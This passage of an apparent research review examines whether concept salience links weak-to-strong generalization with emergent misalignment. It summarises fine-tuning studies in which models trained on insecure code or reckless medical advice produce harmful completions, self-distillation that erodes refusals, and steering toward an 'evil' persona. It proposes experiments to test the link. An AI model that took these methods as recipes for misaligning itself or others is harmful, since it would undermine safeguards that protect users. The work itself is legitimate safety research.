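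Size alone can't explain three different trends in one series of models. Salience might explain them if truth is much easier to read from larger models on the language tasks but not on the other two. Nobody seems to have probed the models on each task to check this.

PGR can fall as students get larger even if their accuracy improves. Suppose a supervisor solves 40% of the puzzles. A small student solves 45% when trained on the supervisor's labels and 50% when trained on correct ones (its ceiling), for a PGR of 50%. A larger student solves 48% and 72%, for a PGR of 25%. PGR falls because the ceiling rises more than the student's accuracy does. A forecast across sizes should predict the student's accuracy and its ceiling separately, as well as PGR.

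Larger models may also be better at representing their supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues list this as a way their experiment could mislead. Future models will probably have salient representations of human behaviour, so imitating a human supervisor might be easier for them than imitating a small model was for GPT-4. If truth and the supervisor's errors both become more salient with size, PGR could rise or fall.

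Studies of open models have not settled this question. Xue and colleagues kept the strong model fixed in each experiment, and the main open-model study since then varies the amount of pre-training rather than model size.

### Emergent misalignment and size

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* has the largest comparison of model sizes for emergent misalignment, covering GPT-4o and 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code. Both copies then completed 240 sentences three times each, and a judge scored the completions from 0 to 10. In one sentence, the speaker starts to say what they would do if someone they trusted betrayed them. The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that the speaker would end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code wrote that the speaker would go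 after the person with a gun.

The effect of the insecure code is the difference between the two copies' average scores. The researchers trained the open models twice with different random seeds, and five of the 12 showed a significant effect at least once:

| Model | Parameters | Effect, first run | Effect, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
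| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Across all 13 models, size and effect correlated at 0.67 (p = 0.012). Most of this correlation comes from the models above 200 billion parameters, including GPT-4o, whose size is a third-party estimate. The effect was reversed in GPT-OSS-20B, whose insecure copy scored 0.97 points better than its secure one.

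The researchers suggest a capacity threshold at around 200 billion parameters, because only models above that size showed a significant effect in both runs. But the average effect was larger for Llama-3.1-70B (1.53) than for Qwen3-235B (1.12), so the threshold depends on using significance as the criterion. It also depends on how we count parameters. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B are mixture-of-experts models, which use only about 37 billion and 22 billion parameters for each token. Llama uses all 70 billion, so it is the largest of the three by that count.

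The threshold disappears when the training data change. After fine-tuning on reckless medical advice, all 12 models tested became misaligned, and the correlation with size rose to 0.90. Some of the test sentences are about safety and harm, which makes them closer to medical advice than to code. Still, small models can become misaligned, so a capacity limit can't explain why so few did after training on insecure code.

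Other studies of size disagree:

- Dickson and colleagues (2025) tested models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. As *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports their result, larger models were less misaligned (r = −0.63), but the correlation was not significant (p = 0.07). These figures imply about nine models, too few to rule out a true correlation of zero.
- Chua and colleagues (2025), according to the same paper, trained two Qwen3 models on medical data. The 32-billion-parameter model gave about 42% misaligned answers and the 8-billion-parameter one between 0% and 9%. Insecure code had no effect on the larger one.
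- *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* finds no clear relationship with size among its eight models. The two newest, Gemma 4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, were the least susceptible.

Qwen3.8-27B's behaviour hardly changed on any dataset. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* suggests that the small add-on used for fine-tuning may have less effect on this model's unusual architecture, so the result may not reflect the model's salience or size. The matched experiment's test on new medical questions would identify a model that had failed to learn.

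The smoothest trend with model size comes from a different kind of training. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) took 20 harmful requests that their models initially refused or answered safely. They showed the model each request with a harmless cue, the word "Excellent", and trained it to give the resulting response without the cue. They repeated this with each updated model, and over many rounds the models began to comply with harmful requests in general.

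Compliance increased more in larger models across six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The smallest model became slightly less compliant, while the largest model's compliance rose by 64 and 65 percentage points on two benchmarks. But in the main experiment, the 14-billion-parameter model's compliance rose by 66 points on the first benchmark, from 31% to 97%, so the trend probably flattens among the largest models. The smaller models also started out more compliant, which left them less room to increase.

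This outcome is compliance with harmful requests, whereas emergent misalignment is harm that nobody asked for, but the proposed explanation is relevant to both. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a cue in the prompt shifts a larger model's output more, which gives each round of training a stronger signal. If they are right, the trend they found with model size comes from the ability to use context, not from how salient a bad character is.

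### Are the large models just overtrained?

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* also argues that misalignment is an artefact of training for too long. The researchers saved checkpoints of the open models throughout about 40 steps of training on insecure code. For each run that ended in misalignment, they found the last checkpoint at which the model trained on insecure code was not significantly more misaligned than the one trained on secure code. By then, the models had learned 93% of the coding task on average, and at least 90% in five of the seven runs. OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't provide such checkpoints for GPT-4o, so the researchers cut the learning rate to 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

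If the argument is right, it could explain part of the correlation with size. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of its first run, so most of its training came afterward. Qwen3-30B-Base showed no significant misalignment until after step 32. The same number of steps may therefore amount to more overtraining for a model that learns faster. An experimenter could test this by comparing models once each has learned, say, 90% of the task.

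The models learned the narrow task first, which also seems to count against the salience hypothesis. If fine-tuning favours the most salient concept that fits, the bad character should appear early. However, each copy produced only 720 completions, so a small early shift could have occurred without reaching significance. Wang and colleagues' toxic persona latent also became more active in models whose misaligned-answer rate was still zero.

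The pattern doesn't hold for medical advice either. Misalignment appeared after the models had learned 39% of the task on average, and no run avoided it while keeping 90% of task performance. Early stopping is therefore a partial remedy at best. The salience hypothesis would predict roughly this contrast with code if reckless medical advice calls up a bad character more strongly than insecure code does. We would also expect the contrast if the test questions resemble the medical data more than the code data.

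The same experiments offer some evidence against a single feature controlling both truthfulness and good conduct. The researchers gave the models TruthfulQA, a test of whether they repeat common misconceptions. Of the 15 runs that became misaligned or less truthful after training on code, only five became both. Loss of truthfulness also correlated much more strongly with progress on the coding task (0.62 on average) than misalignment did (0.07). If one feature of honest and competent answering controlled both, we would expect truthfulness and good conduct to decline together more often.

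### How size can produce a false forecast

Suppose a truth probe's accuracy correlates at 0.9 with the logarithm of model size, and PGR correlates at 0.8 with it. Even if the probe's accuracy and PGR have no other connection, their correlation will be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. That is just enough to be significant with eight strong models, so the probe would pass as a forecast. The number of entries in the model's activations might also pass, even though it doesn't measure truth.

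Model size can also make misalignment and PGR appear linked. If misalignment correlates with size at 0.67, it will correlate with PGR at 0.54 even if they share no mechanism.

The usual remedy is a partial correlation, which estimates how closely salience $S$ and outcome $Y$ are related once we account for size $N$:

$$r_{SY \cdot N} = \frac{r_{SY} - r_{SN}\,r_{YN}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{SN}^2)(1 - r_{YN}^2)}}$$

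With the numbers above, an observed correlation of 0.72 gives a partial correlation of 0, and an observed correlation of 0.85 gives 0.50. With eight models, a partial correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be significant, which requires an observed correlation of about 0.92. So when salience and size are this closely related, it is hard to separate their effects using eight models of eight different sizes, and it would be better to include several models of each size.

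### Models of the same size

Existing results include a few comparisons between models of the same size. DeepSeek-V3.1 and its base version both have 671 billion parameters, but insecure code had an average effect of 3.74 points on DeepSeek-V3.1 and 1.82 on the base version. They differ mainly in the later training that turned the base model into a chat model. This agrees with another finding in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, that models with higher alignment scores before fine-tuning lost more (r = −0.60, with or without controlling for size).

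The starting score is measured before any fine-tuning, so it could serve as a forecast. But a model that starts with a high score can drop further, and the researchers acknowledge that such models may simply be more sensitive to any kind of fine-tuning.

Vetter and colleagues steered four models, three of which have between 7 and 9 billion parameters. The order of steerability matched the order of misalignment only after training on medical advice, both among these three models and among all four.

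Models of the same size from different developers differ in their pre-training data, architecture and chat training, any of which could affect both salience and the outcome. Ideally, an experimenter would vary only the pre-training data. Askin and colleagues did this with small models and artificial tasks, but they consider a full sweep too compute-intensive for natural language. Comparing checkpoints of an existing model takes less compute, but it varies how much the model has learned rather than the data it learned from.

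### Weak-to-strong generalization during pretraining

In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. The task was to judge which of two replies is more helpful or, in a second dataset, more harmless. They trained each checkpoint on 4,000 labels from a weak supervisor, a model of about a billion parameters from the same family, and tested it on 4,000 other examples.

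At the earliest checkpoints, the strong model did worse than its supervisor. Its accuracy then rose above the supervisor's and levelled off, with some fluctuation. Yao and colleagues give Pythia's first 15 checkpoints as an example of the early stage where the strong model does worse. Those checkpoints cover about 8 billion of Pythia's 300 billion training tokens, so the ability to learn from weak labels appeared fairly early.

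Their theory describes pre-training as a head start. Let the unit vector $v$ be the direction of the true concept and $w_T$ the strong model's direction after $T$ steps on weak labels. If $w_0$ starts close enough to $v$, the expected squared distance between them satisfies, roughly,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert w_T - v \rVert^2 \leq q^T D_0 + (1 - q^T)\,D_\infty$$

where $q$ is slightly below 1. $D_0$ is the largest squared distance at which the guarantee still applies, and $D_\infty$ is a lower value that depends on the supervisor's bias and the noise in training. As $T$ grows, the bound moves from the first towards the second. A model that starts from a random direction learns almost nothing in the same number of steps, even from correct labels.

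This suggests PGR should depend on salience through a threshold. In one simulation, the supervisor's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the truth. A student that started at 0.1 never overtook it, while students that started at 0.7 or more did so quickly. But the threshold also depends on the training recipe. In another simulation, a student with a fairly poor start could succeed if the learning rate was right.

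Yao and colleagues also trained a linear probe on correct labels at each checkpoint. The following table compares its accuracy with the model's pre-training evaluation loss as a predictor of weak-to-strong accuracy. $R^2$ is the share of variance that each accounts for, and the rank correlations with loss are negative because a lower loss is better:

| Model and task | Probe: $R^2$ | Probe: rank correlation | Loss: $R^2$ | Loss: rank correlation |
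|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.37 | −0.51 |
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.26 | −0.62 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.45 | −0.49 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.35 | −0.47 |

This is the closest published test of a truth probe as a forecast of weak-to-strong accuracy, because the supervisor stays the same while the strong model varies. The researchers conclude that the probe predicts better than the loss. This is clearly true for Pythia, but for OLMo the loss predicts about as well on one task by $R^2$ and better on the other by rank.

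Yao and colleagues describe the strong model in these experiments as a linear layer on top of a frozen network. The probe is also a linear layer on that network's final activations, so the correlation compares two similar classifiers, one trained on weak labels and the other on correct ones. It would be surprising if their performance didn't rise together. The correlation might not hold for fine-tuning that changes the network itself.

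Second, the plots that show this relationship use the first 50 checkpoints, and almost every ability improves during early pre-training. Comparing checkpoints removes model size as a confounder but introduces another, the amount of training. Later checkpoints would be a harder test because their accuracy fluctuates without a clear trend. If the probe could predict which of them do slightly better, general improvement would be a much less likely explanation.

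### Persona vectors during pretraining

Moskvoretskii and colleagues built persona vectors at 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, between 4 billion and 6.1 trillion tokens into training. The first usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training, or about 13 billion tokens. They may exist earlier, but the method can't find them until the model can write coherently in character. At 21 billion tokens, steering towards evil already worked well. Given the start of a sentence about how Alex would handle his business competitors, the steered model wrote that he decided to kill them.

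Traits developed at different rates. Steering towards evil reached full strength almost as soon as the researchers could measure it, while steering towards humour barely worked even at the end of training. This difference is useful for a forecast because two concepts that mature at different times can't both depend on the total amount of training in the same way.

The vectors kept changing after they appeared. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the final ones, yet could steer the finished chat model. In Apertus-8B, vectors appeared at the first available checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through pretraining, but most of the earlier evil vectors had little effect on the chat version. An experimenter should therefore build a new vector at each checkpoint.

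The researchers did not fine-tune any checkpoint on harmful data, so we don't know whether susceptibility to emergent misalignment follows the same course. If the salience hypothesis is right and steering measures salience, susceptibility should appear early and then change little. Continued growth over the remaining trillions of tokens would need an explanation other than steerability.

### Can the two studies be combined?

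The published results can't be combined directly. The weak-to-strong study used OLMo-7B and the persona study used OLMo-3-7B, which is a different generation of model with different pre-training data. Pythia and Apertus each appear in only one of the two studies. Checkpoints from the two studies would not be equivalent even if their token counts matched.

The simplest solution is to run both kinds of fine-tuning on OLMo-3-7B. Its developers released checkpoints about every 4 billion tokens, and the persona measurements already exist for 17 of them. The experimenter could take 12 checkpoints from 13 billion tokens onward and train each on four of the matched experiment's arms: correct, weak-label, harmful and broadly harmful. Three runs per arm at each checkpoint would make 144 runs, as many as in the full experiment with eight models. The weak supervisor would stay the same throughout.

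These checkpoints have no chat training, so the early ones may not give usable answers to medical questions. One option is to test for misalignment with sentence completions, as *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* does for this reason. Another is to give every checkpoint the same short round of chat training and take the salience measurements afterward. Early checkpoints may also have a ceiling below the supervisor's accuracy, so the analysis can't rely on PGR alone.

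Neighbouring checkpoints are very similar, so 12 of them provide less information than 12 separate models. Salience and the outcome could also both rise during pretraining without one forecasting the other, so the experimenter should test whether the change in salience from one checkpoint to the next predicts the change in the outcome. The most informative stretch of pretraining would be one where the two kinds of salience diverge. If truth keeps getting easier to read after the effect of steering towards evil has levelled off, the same-rule reading predicts that weak-label accuracy will keep rising while the misaligned-answer rate stays roughly flat.

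These results would still cover only one model size. OLMo 3 also comes in a 32-billion-parameter version, so the experimenter could run the same tests on a few of its checkpoints and see whether the relationship found in the smaller model predicts the results.

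## Does changing a concept's salience change how far training generalizes?

Several experiments on emergent misalignment have interfered with a bad character during harmful fine-tuning, and the rate of misaligned answers changed a great deal. Only one comparable experiment exists for weak-to-strong generalization. It tried to make a task more salient before training on weak labels, and PGR rose, but nobody measured whether the task became more salient.

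Predicting PGR from the salience of truth doesn't show that salience affects PGR, because something else, such as the amount of pre-training, could raise both. To test whether it does, an experimenter has to change the salience of truth in one model, keep the data and training recipe the same, and see whether PGR changes.

Changing a concept's salience before training tests the hypothesis directly. Blocking the concept during training shows only that training uses it, not that greater salience would make training generalize further.

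### Raising salience with unlabelled text

Burns and colleagues ran their experiment on predicting which chatbot reply people prefer, where PGR was only about 10%. Before giving the strong model any weak labels, they trained it to predict the text of the conversations and replies, without preference labels. The text included even the replies people had ranked worst, so in principle it didn't reveal which ones they preferred. The idea came from earlier work in which a language model trained on online reviews learned to represent their sentiment.

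The extra training also helped models that later learned from correct labels, so Burns and colleagues gave the ceiling model the same extra training. PGR still rose by about 10–20% (apparently percentage points). It reached 30–40% when they also stopped training at the best point, which they could find only by using the correct labels.

The salience hypothesis predicts this result, but other explanations are possible. The researchers didn't probe the model before and after the extra training, so we don't know whether human preferences became easier to read. They also don't report a control trained on the same amount of unrelated text. Some of the replies may have come from people or stronger models, so the text could have taught the model what a good reply looks like.

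The equivalent experiment for emergent misalignment would train a model on stories about malicious characters and then on bad medical advice. *Alignment Pretraining* comes closest, but changing how AI was portrayed in the pre-training text didn't stop its models from becoming misaligned. This result would be evidence against the salience hypothesis if the change had made a bad character less salient, but it may only have made the models less likely to act like one by default, without reducing how much they knew about such characters.

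### Blocking a bad character during training

In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on insecure code and computed a persona direction from misaligned and aligned answers. In a new training run, they removed this direction from the activations in a band of late layers, then tested the model without the removal. Misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when they removed a random direction instead. Each condition had only one training run, but with 800 answers per condition, the difference between about 13 misaligned answers and about 35 with the random direction is unlikely to be sampling noise.

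If fine-tuning selects the most salient concept that fits, as the salience hypothesis holds, a model that can't use the bad character should instead learn the narrow solution of writing insecure code. Of the code the trained models wrote, 8.0% was insecure when the persona direction was removed and 10.4% when the random direction was removed, so the choice of direction made little difference to the narrow lesson. Training without any removal gave 27.8%. If that figure is on the same scale, removing either direction weakened the narrow lesson considerably.

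In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) used activation directions fixed before any harmful training. To find them, Nadaf ran the same responses through Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct under two instructions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. Because the responses were identical, any difference in activations came from the description of the speaker. The directions for four unrelated domains overlapped far more than chance would predict, and Nadaf combined them into a subspace, a set of directions that can be removed together.

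Removing this subspace throughout training on harmful advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace with the same number of directions left them at 27.5%. Adding increasing amounts of it to the untouched model raised misaligned answers from 0% to 45.4%, while a random vector of the same size caused none. Removing the subspace only after training, while the misaligned model was answering questions, eliminated just 36% of the misalignment.

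In Nadaf's experiment, the model didn't fall back on the narrow solution. Its score for giving bad advice in the training domain fell from 0.902 to 0. That score comes from the same judge ratings as the misaligned-answer rate, so the drop isn't independent evidence about what the model learned. Removing the subspace may have taken away the model's ability to portray any bad character, and Nadaf didn't run the test that could show this. The random subspace was also a rather weak control, because it probably accounted for a much smaller share of the model's activations.

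Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, got a better result on this point with a penalty instead of outright removal. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a copy misaligned by bad financial advice, and kept 20 sparse-autoencoder latents that could both cause and reduce misalignment when used for steering. They then trained new copies with an extra term in the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{fine-tuning}} + \lambda \sum_k \max\left(0,\; z_k - z_k^{\text{original}}\right)^2$$

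Here $z_k$ is the activity of latent $k$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, which is averaged over the tokens of the training answers. The penalty applies only when a latent becomes more active than in the original model. For latents that misalignment makes less active, the sign is reversed.

A moderate penalty cut misaligned answers from 40% to 21% with almost no loss of coherence. A penalty 100 times stronger cut them to 2.8% but made 12% of answers incoherent. Penalizing the same 20 latents also reduced misalignment in other subjects. Averaged over six training domains, an intermediate penalty reduced misalignment by 93% and the narrow bad advice by only about 4%, both relative to ordinary training. Penalizing random latents did not produce this benefit. So these models learned something close to the narrow solution, as the salience hypothesis predicts.

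With more passes through the data, however, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found new latents in the same layer that could steer the model towards misalignment, and penalizing those as well kept misalignment lower. Training had apparently produced other representations of much the same character, which fits the earlier finding that several different vectors can steer a model towards evil. This suggests that salience may affect how quickly training reaches a concept more than whether it reaches it at all.

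### Removing a direction and subtracting a vector

Interfering with a bad persona during training can also make misalignment worse. Drake and Eberstadt trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical advice, updating all its weights. When they steered the model away from the persona during training, misaligned answers rose from 24.2% to 49.7%, averaged over three runs. When they steered with random vectors of the same size instead, the rate was between 15.5% and 19.4%.

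Steering away subtracts a fixed amount $c$ along the unit vector $\hat{v}$, whereas removal takes out whatever amount is there:

$$\text{steering away: } h \leftarrow h - c\,\hat{v} \qquad\qquad \text{removal: } h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}$$

Suppose an activation has a value of 3 along the persona direction, and the harmful answers are easiest to produce at 5. Steering with $c = 4$ lowers the value to −1. Training can compensate by raising the value before steering from 3 to 9, since 9 − 4 = 5. When the steering stops, the value is 9, which is further towards the bad character than ordinary training would have taken the model. With removal, the value is always set to 0, so raising it beforehand would not make the harmful answers easier to produce.

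Steering towards the persona should do the reverse, which is the idea behind the method for preventing a trait in *Persona Vectors*.

The difference between the operations may not fully explain the reversal. Drake and Eberstadt attribute it to the training data. They argue that the persona is a shortcut for learning insecure code but only part of a more distributed solution for bad medical advice, so pushing against it reduces misalignment in the first case and increases it in the second. Nadaf attributes the reversal to the operation, because removal also reduced misalignment after full fine-tuning on the same medical data, from 21.4% to 9.8%. But Drake and Eberstadt did that removal on an already trained 32-billion-parameter model, so the model's size and the timing also differed.

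Nadaf's own result is better evidence, since removal during training did work with harmful advice, though with a different training method. An experimenter could settle the question by retraining the 7-billion-parameter model on the medical data and removing the persona direction instead of subtracting it.

### Dependence on the training method

The training method can change the outcome even when the model and data stay the same. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. The rank limits how many independent directions that addition can have in each weight matrix, a limit that full fine-tuning doesn't have.

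Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on insecure code with both methods. LoRA at rank 32 produced 3.4% misaligned answers, and full fine-tuning only 0.3%, a contrast that held across four training runs of each kind. In a separate series of runs, the rate fell steadily as the rank increased:

| LoRA rank | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% |
| 32 | 5.1% |
| 64 | 1.3% |

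The activations showed a similar pattern. Their change during training pointed towards the persona at rank 1 (cosine similarity 0.17), less so at higher ranks, and slightly away from it after full fine-tuning (−0.10). But full fine-tuning on secure code also moved the activations slightly away from the persona, so the reversal is not specific to harmful data.

Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank addition has too little capacity to learn the narrow task separately, so training uses the existing persona as a shortcut, while full fine-tuning has enough capacity to do so. This explanation can't hold in general, because full fine-tuning on bad medical advice gave about 22% misaligned answers in the same model. Wang and colleagues also made GPT-4o misaligned by full fine-tuning on insecure code.

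These results show that measurements of the model before fine-tuning aren't enough to predict how far training generalizes. The model's probe scores, latents and steering slopes are the same whether LoRA or full fine-tuning follows, so they can't by themselves explain the difference between 3.4% and 0.3%. A prediction based on a salience score also has to account for the training method.

If the capacity explanation is right, a student with little room to learn new patterns should also be less able to copy its weak supervisor's errors, so PGR should be higher at low ranks as long as the truth is salient enough. Training students at the four ranks in the table and with full fine-tuning would test this with little compute. Each student should be compared with a ceiling model trained on correct labels at the same rank, or with full fine-tuning if the student used it, because low ranks may limit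 the ceiling model too.

### Efficiency and stability

According to *Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, the broad solution is more efficient than the narrow one, meaning it reaches a lower loss for a given size of change, and more stable, meaning it holds up better when perturbed.

The low rate after full fine-tuning on insecure code suggests that a model can sometimes learn the narrow solution without the extra penalty used in that paper. Drake and Eberstadt also tested whether the size of the weight change was responsible, by penalizing distance from the original weights during full fine-tuning. This penalty should favour the broad solution if that solution needs a smaller change. Across four settings, including no penalty, misaligned answers stayed between 0.1% and 1.1%, while the insecure-code rate fell from 9.9% to 0%. Here, limiting the size of the change didn't push the model towards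 the broad solution. The test used one run per setting and one kind of harmful data.

Efficiency and stability might also explain why a student drops its supervisor's errors, but efficiency could do so only when training makes small changes to the weights. In the earlier three-answer example, relying on the truth lowers the loss on the weak labels only to 1.30 bits, while copying the supervisor perfectly lowers it to 0. If training could change the weights without limit, the student would learn to copy the supervisor, including its errors.

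Suppose the truth is already salient to the student and the supervisor's habits are not. A small weight change might then lower the loss to 1.30 by using the truth, but only to 1.45 by copying the supervisor. A change five times as large might still give 1.30 with the truth but 0.60 with copying. The student would use the truth first and copy the supervisor's errors later, which would explain why Burns and colleagues often saw accuracy rise and then fall within a single pass through the data. In the harmful arm, the broad and narrow solutions can both fit every answer, so a larger change wouldn't have to favour the narrow one.

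To measure efficiency with weak labels, the experimenter needs a model that has learned the supervisor's habits but not the truth. One way to get one is to use questions with three possible answers, selected so that a third of the supervisor's labels are correct and the rest are split evenly between the two wrong answers. Knowing the correct answer then doesn't help a student predict the supervisor's label, so the student has to learn the supervisor's habits. The experimenter trains a second student on correct labels, scales both students' weight changes to the same size, and compares their losses on the original weak labels.

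To measure stability, the experimenter would add random noise to the weights of an ordinary weak-label student. If the truth is the more stable solution, answers that repeat the supervisor's errors should change before correct ones. The comparison should use answers given with equal confidence, since uncertain answers of either kind change more easily. No published study seems to have applied these two measures to weak labels.

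### A matched intervention

The most direct test would change the salience of truth and of a bad character in the same way, in the same model. Subtracting a vector won't do, because training can compensate for it. A better choice is to rescale the activations along a direction:

$$h \leftarrow h + (k - 1)\left[(h - \bar{h}) \cdot \hat{v}\right]\hat{v}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation on neutral text. At $k = 1$ nothing changes, at $k = 0$ all variation along the direction disappears, and at $k = 2$ the variation doubles. In the theory of Xue and colleagues, doubling a feature makes its pattern four times as strong. With their regularization set to 0.1, a faint pattern of strength 0.01 would then keep 29% of its size instead of 9%. The rescaling therefore changes salience in the sense their theory uses.

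The experimenter can compute both directions from the questions reserved for probes. The truth direction is the activation on the correct answer minus the average activation on the two wrong answers. The bad-character direction is the activation on the harmful answer minus the activation on the harmless wrong answer. Subtracting only the harmless wrong answer in both cases would build in some overlap, which could be mistaken for a shared feature. The bad-character direction may represent harmful content more than a harmful speaker, so the experimenter should first check that steering along it causes misaligned answers outside medicine.

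The controls should be random directions along which the model's activations vary as much as they do along the concept directions. Otherwise, rescaling the controls might have little effect just because the activations barely vary along them. Before any fine-tuning, the experimenter should check that rescaling worked. Doubling the truth component should reduce the number of labels needed to train a truth probe and leave the steering slope for the bad character about the same. If a probe still detects truth easily at $k = 0$, the model represents truth along other directions too, and the experimenter should rescale a subspace instead.

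Two concepts and two controls, each with $k$ set to 0 or 2, give eight altered conditions, plus one unaltered condition. Each condition needs the correct, weak-label, harmful and broadly harmful arms, because rescaling could change the reference scores as well as the outcomes. Three runs per arm would make 108 runs per model. The main test would set $k$ back to 1 after training, to measure what the model learned. A second test would keep $k$ at its training value. A third would rescale an ordinarily trained model only while it answers, to show how much of the effect comes from expression instead of learning.

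The predictions for raising $k$ are:

| Rescaled direction | Same rule | Same feature | Salience is not a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | PGR rises, misaligned-answer rate stays about the same | Both change | Neither changes more than with the controls |
| Bad character | Misaligned-answer rate rises, PGR stays about the same | Both change | Neither changes more than with the controls |

Lowering $k$ should reverse each change. If a single axis runs from honest and competent answers to malicious ones, doubling its scale should let training move the model more easily in either direction, so PGR and misalignment should both rise. A model that is more honest by default should instead be harder to misalign, but rescaling stretches the axis in both directions without moving the model towards the honest end.

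The row for truth can't establish the same-feature reading on its own, because the belief-conflict account also predicts that a model in which truth is more salient will become more misaligned when trained on false answers. The second row would distinguish the two accounts, because the belief-conflict account doesn't predict that rescaling the bad character changes PGR.

The experimenter should run the test with both low-rank and full fine-tuning in at least one model. If rescaling the bad character changes misalignment only at low ranks, salience may matter mainly when training has too little capacity to learn the narrow solution.

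## What pattern of results would show one mechanism?

The best evidence for one mechanism would be a formula fitted to weak-label results that predicts emergent misalignment without refitting. A positive correlation between salience and outcome in both phenomena would be much easier to get, but many things besides a shared mechanism could produce it. Intermediate tests rule out some of these alternatives, although the harder tests probably need more than the eight models in the matched experiment.

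### From a correlation to a forecast that transfers

The easiest test is whether models in which truth is more salient gain more from weak labels, and whether models in which a bad character is more salient become more misaligned. If either correlation were clearly absent, that would count heavily against the hypothesis of a shared mechanism. If both were present, we would learn fairly little, because differences in model size or training could explain them. Pooling different cases can also reverse a relationship. Chen and colleagues found that failure modes with higher starting rates emerged more often after fine-tuning, but within a single failure mode, the runs that ended in failure tended to have slightly lower starting rates.

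A harder test is whether salience improves a forecast that already uses model size, the share of wrong labels, the identity of the dataset and its similarity to the test questions. Promising predictors can fail this kind of test. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models with higher alignment scores before fine-tuning had larger drops when trained on insecure code. But the starting score's correlation with the difference between copies trained on insecure code and copies trained on secure code was only −0.15 (p = 0.50), so it predicts little of the extra harm from insecure code.

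Next, the experimenter should forecast results for models and datasets not used to fit the formula, as Chen and colleagues do. Their results show why the models have to be new. On new datasets but familiar models, their most flexible forecasters reached an AUROC of up to 0.95, compared with 0.92 for logistic regression. On stronger, unseen models, the flexible forecasters fell to between 0.74 and 0.77, and logistic regression did best at 0.79. Even this test was a little easy, because four of the five unseen models had a related model from the same developer in the training set. Holding out whole model families would be safer.

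The hardest test is transfer between the two sides. Let $S$ be a concept's steering slope, in standard deviations above the average for random directions, and let $G$ be the share of the gap that training closes. Suppose the weak-label results fit

$$G = 0.10 + 0.15\,S$$

A model with a truth slope of 2 then closes 40% of its gap. If the same rule governs both results, a model with a bad-character slope of 2 should close 40% of the gap between the correct arm and the broadly harmful arm. The experimenter inserts the bad-character slopes into the formula, changes nothing else, and compares the forecasts $\hat{G}$ with the results:

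$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (G - \hat{G})^2}{\sum (G - \bar{G})^2}$$

A perfect forecaster has an $R^2$ of 1, and one that does no better than predicting the average result $\bar{G}$ every time has an $R^2$ of 0. $R^2$ is a much stricter test than correlation. If the forecasts for four models are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and the results are 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the correlation is perfect but $R^2$ is −6.2. Such a result would mean that salience ranks the models correctly on both sides but the two sides follow different formulas.

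The fairest target for this forecast is the weakly harmful arm, because its labels are as imperfect as the weak labels. The formula should also be derived from one set of models and tested on another. Otherwise, a model that changes a lot under any fine-tuning could make the transfer look successful.

A placebo measure, such as how easily each model can be steered towards humour, would also help. If it predicts PGR and misalignment as accurately as the salience of truth and of a bad character do, the predictions reflect how easily a model changes in general.

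### The regression

One regression can cover both sides. For model $m$, dataset $d$ and training run $r$:

$$G_{mdr} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 H_d + \beta_2 S_{md} + \beta_3 H_d S_{md} + \gamma \cdot X_{md} + u_m + u'_m H_d + v_d + w_{md} + \varepsilon_{mdr}$$

- $H_d$ is the side: 0 for weak labels and 1 for harmful answers. $\beta_1$ is the difference between the sides when salience is at its average.
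- $S_{md}$ is the standardized salience of the matching concept, which is truth for weak labels and a bad character for harmful answers. $\beta_2$ is the effect of one extra standard deviation of salience on weak-label results.
- $H_d S_{md}$ is the interaction. $\beta_3$ is how much the effect of salience changes on the harmful side.
- $X_{md}$ stands for the controls, such as the logarithm of model size, the error rate and data similarity.
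- $u_m$ is how much further than expected a model generalizes from weak labels, and $u'_m$ is how much this differs for harmful answers.
- $v_d$ is how strongly a dataset affects all models.
- $w_{md}$ is anything peculiar to one model on one dataset.
- $\varepsilon_{mdr}$ is the variation between training runs.

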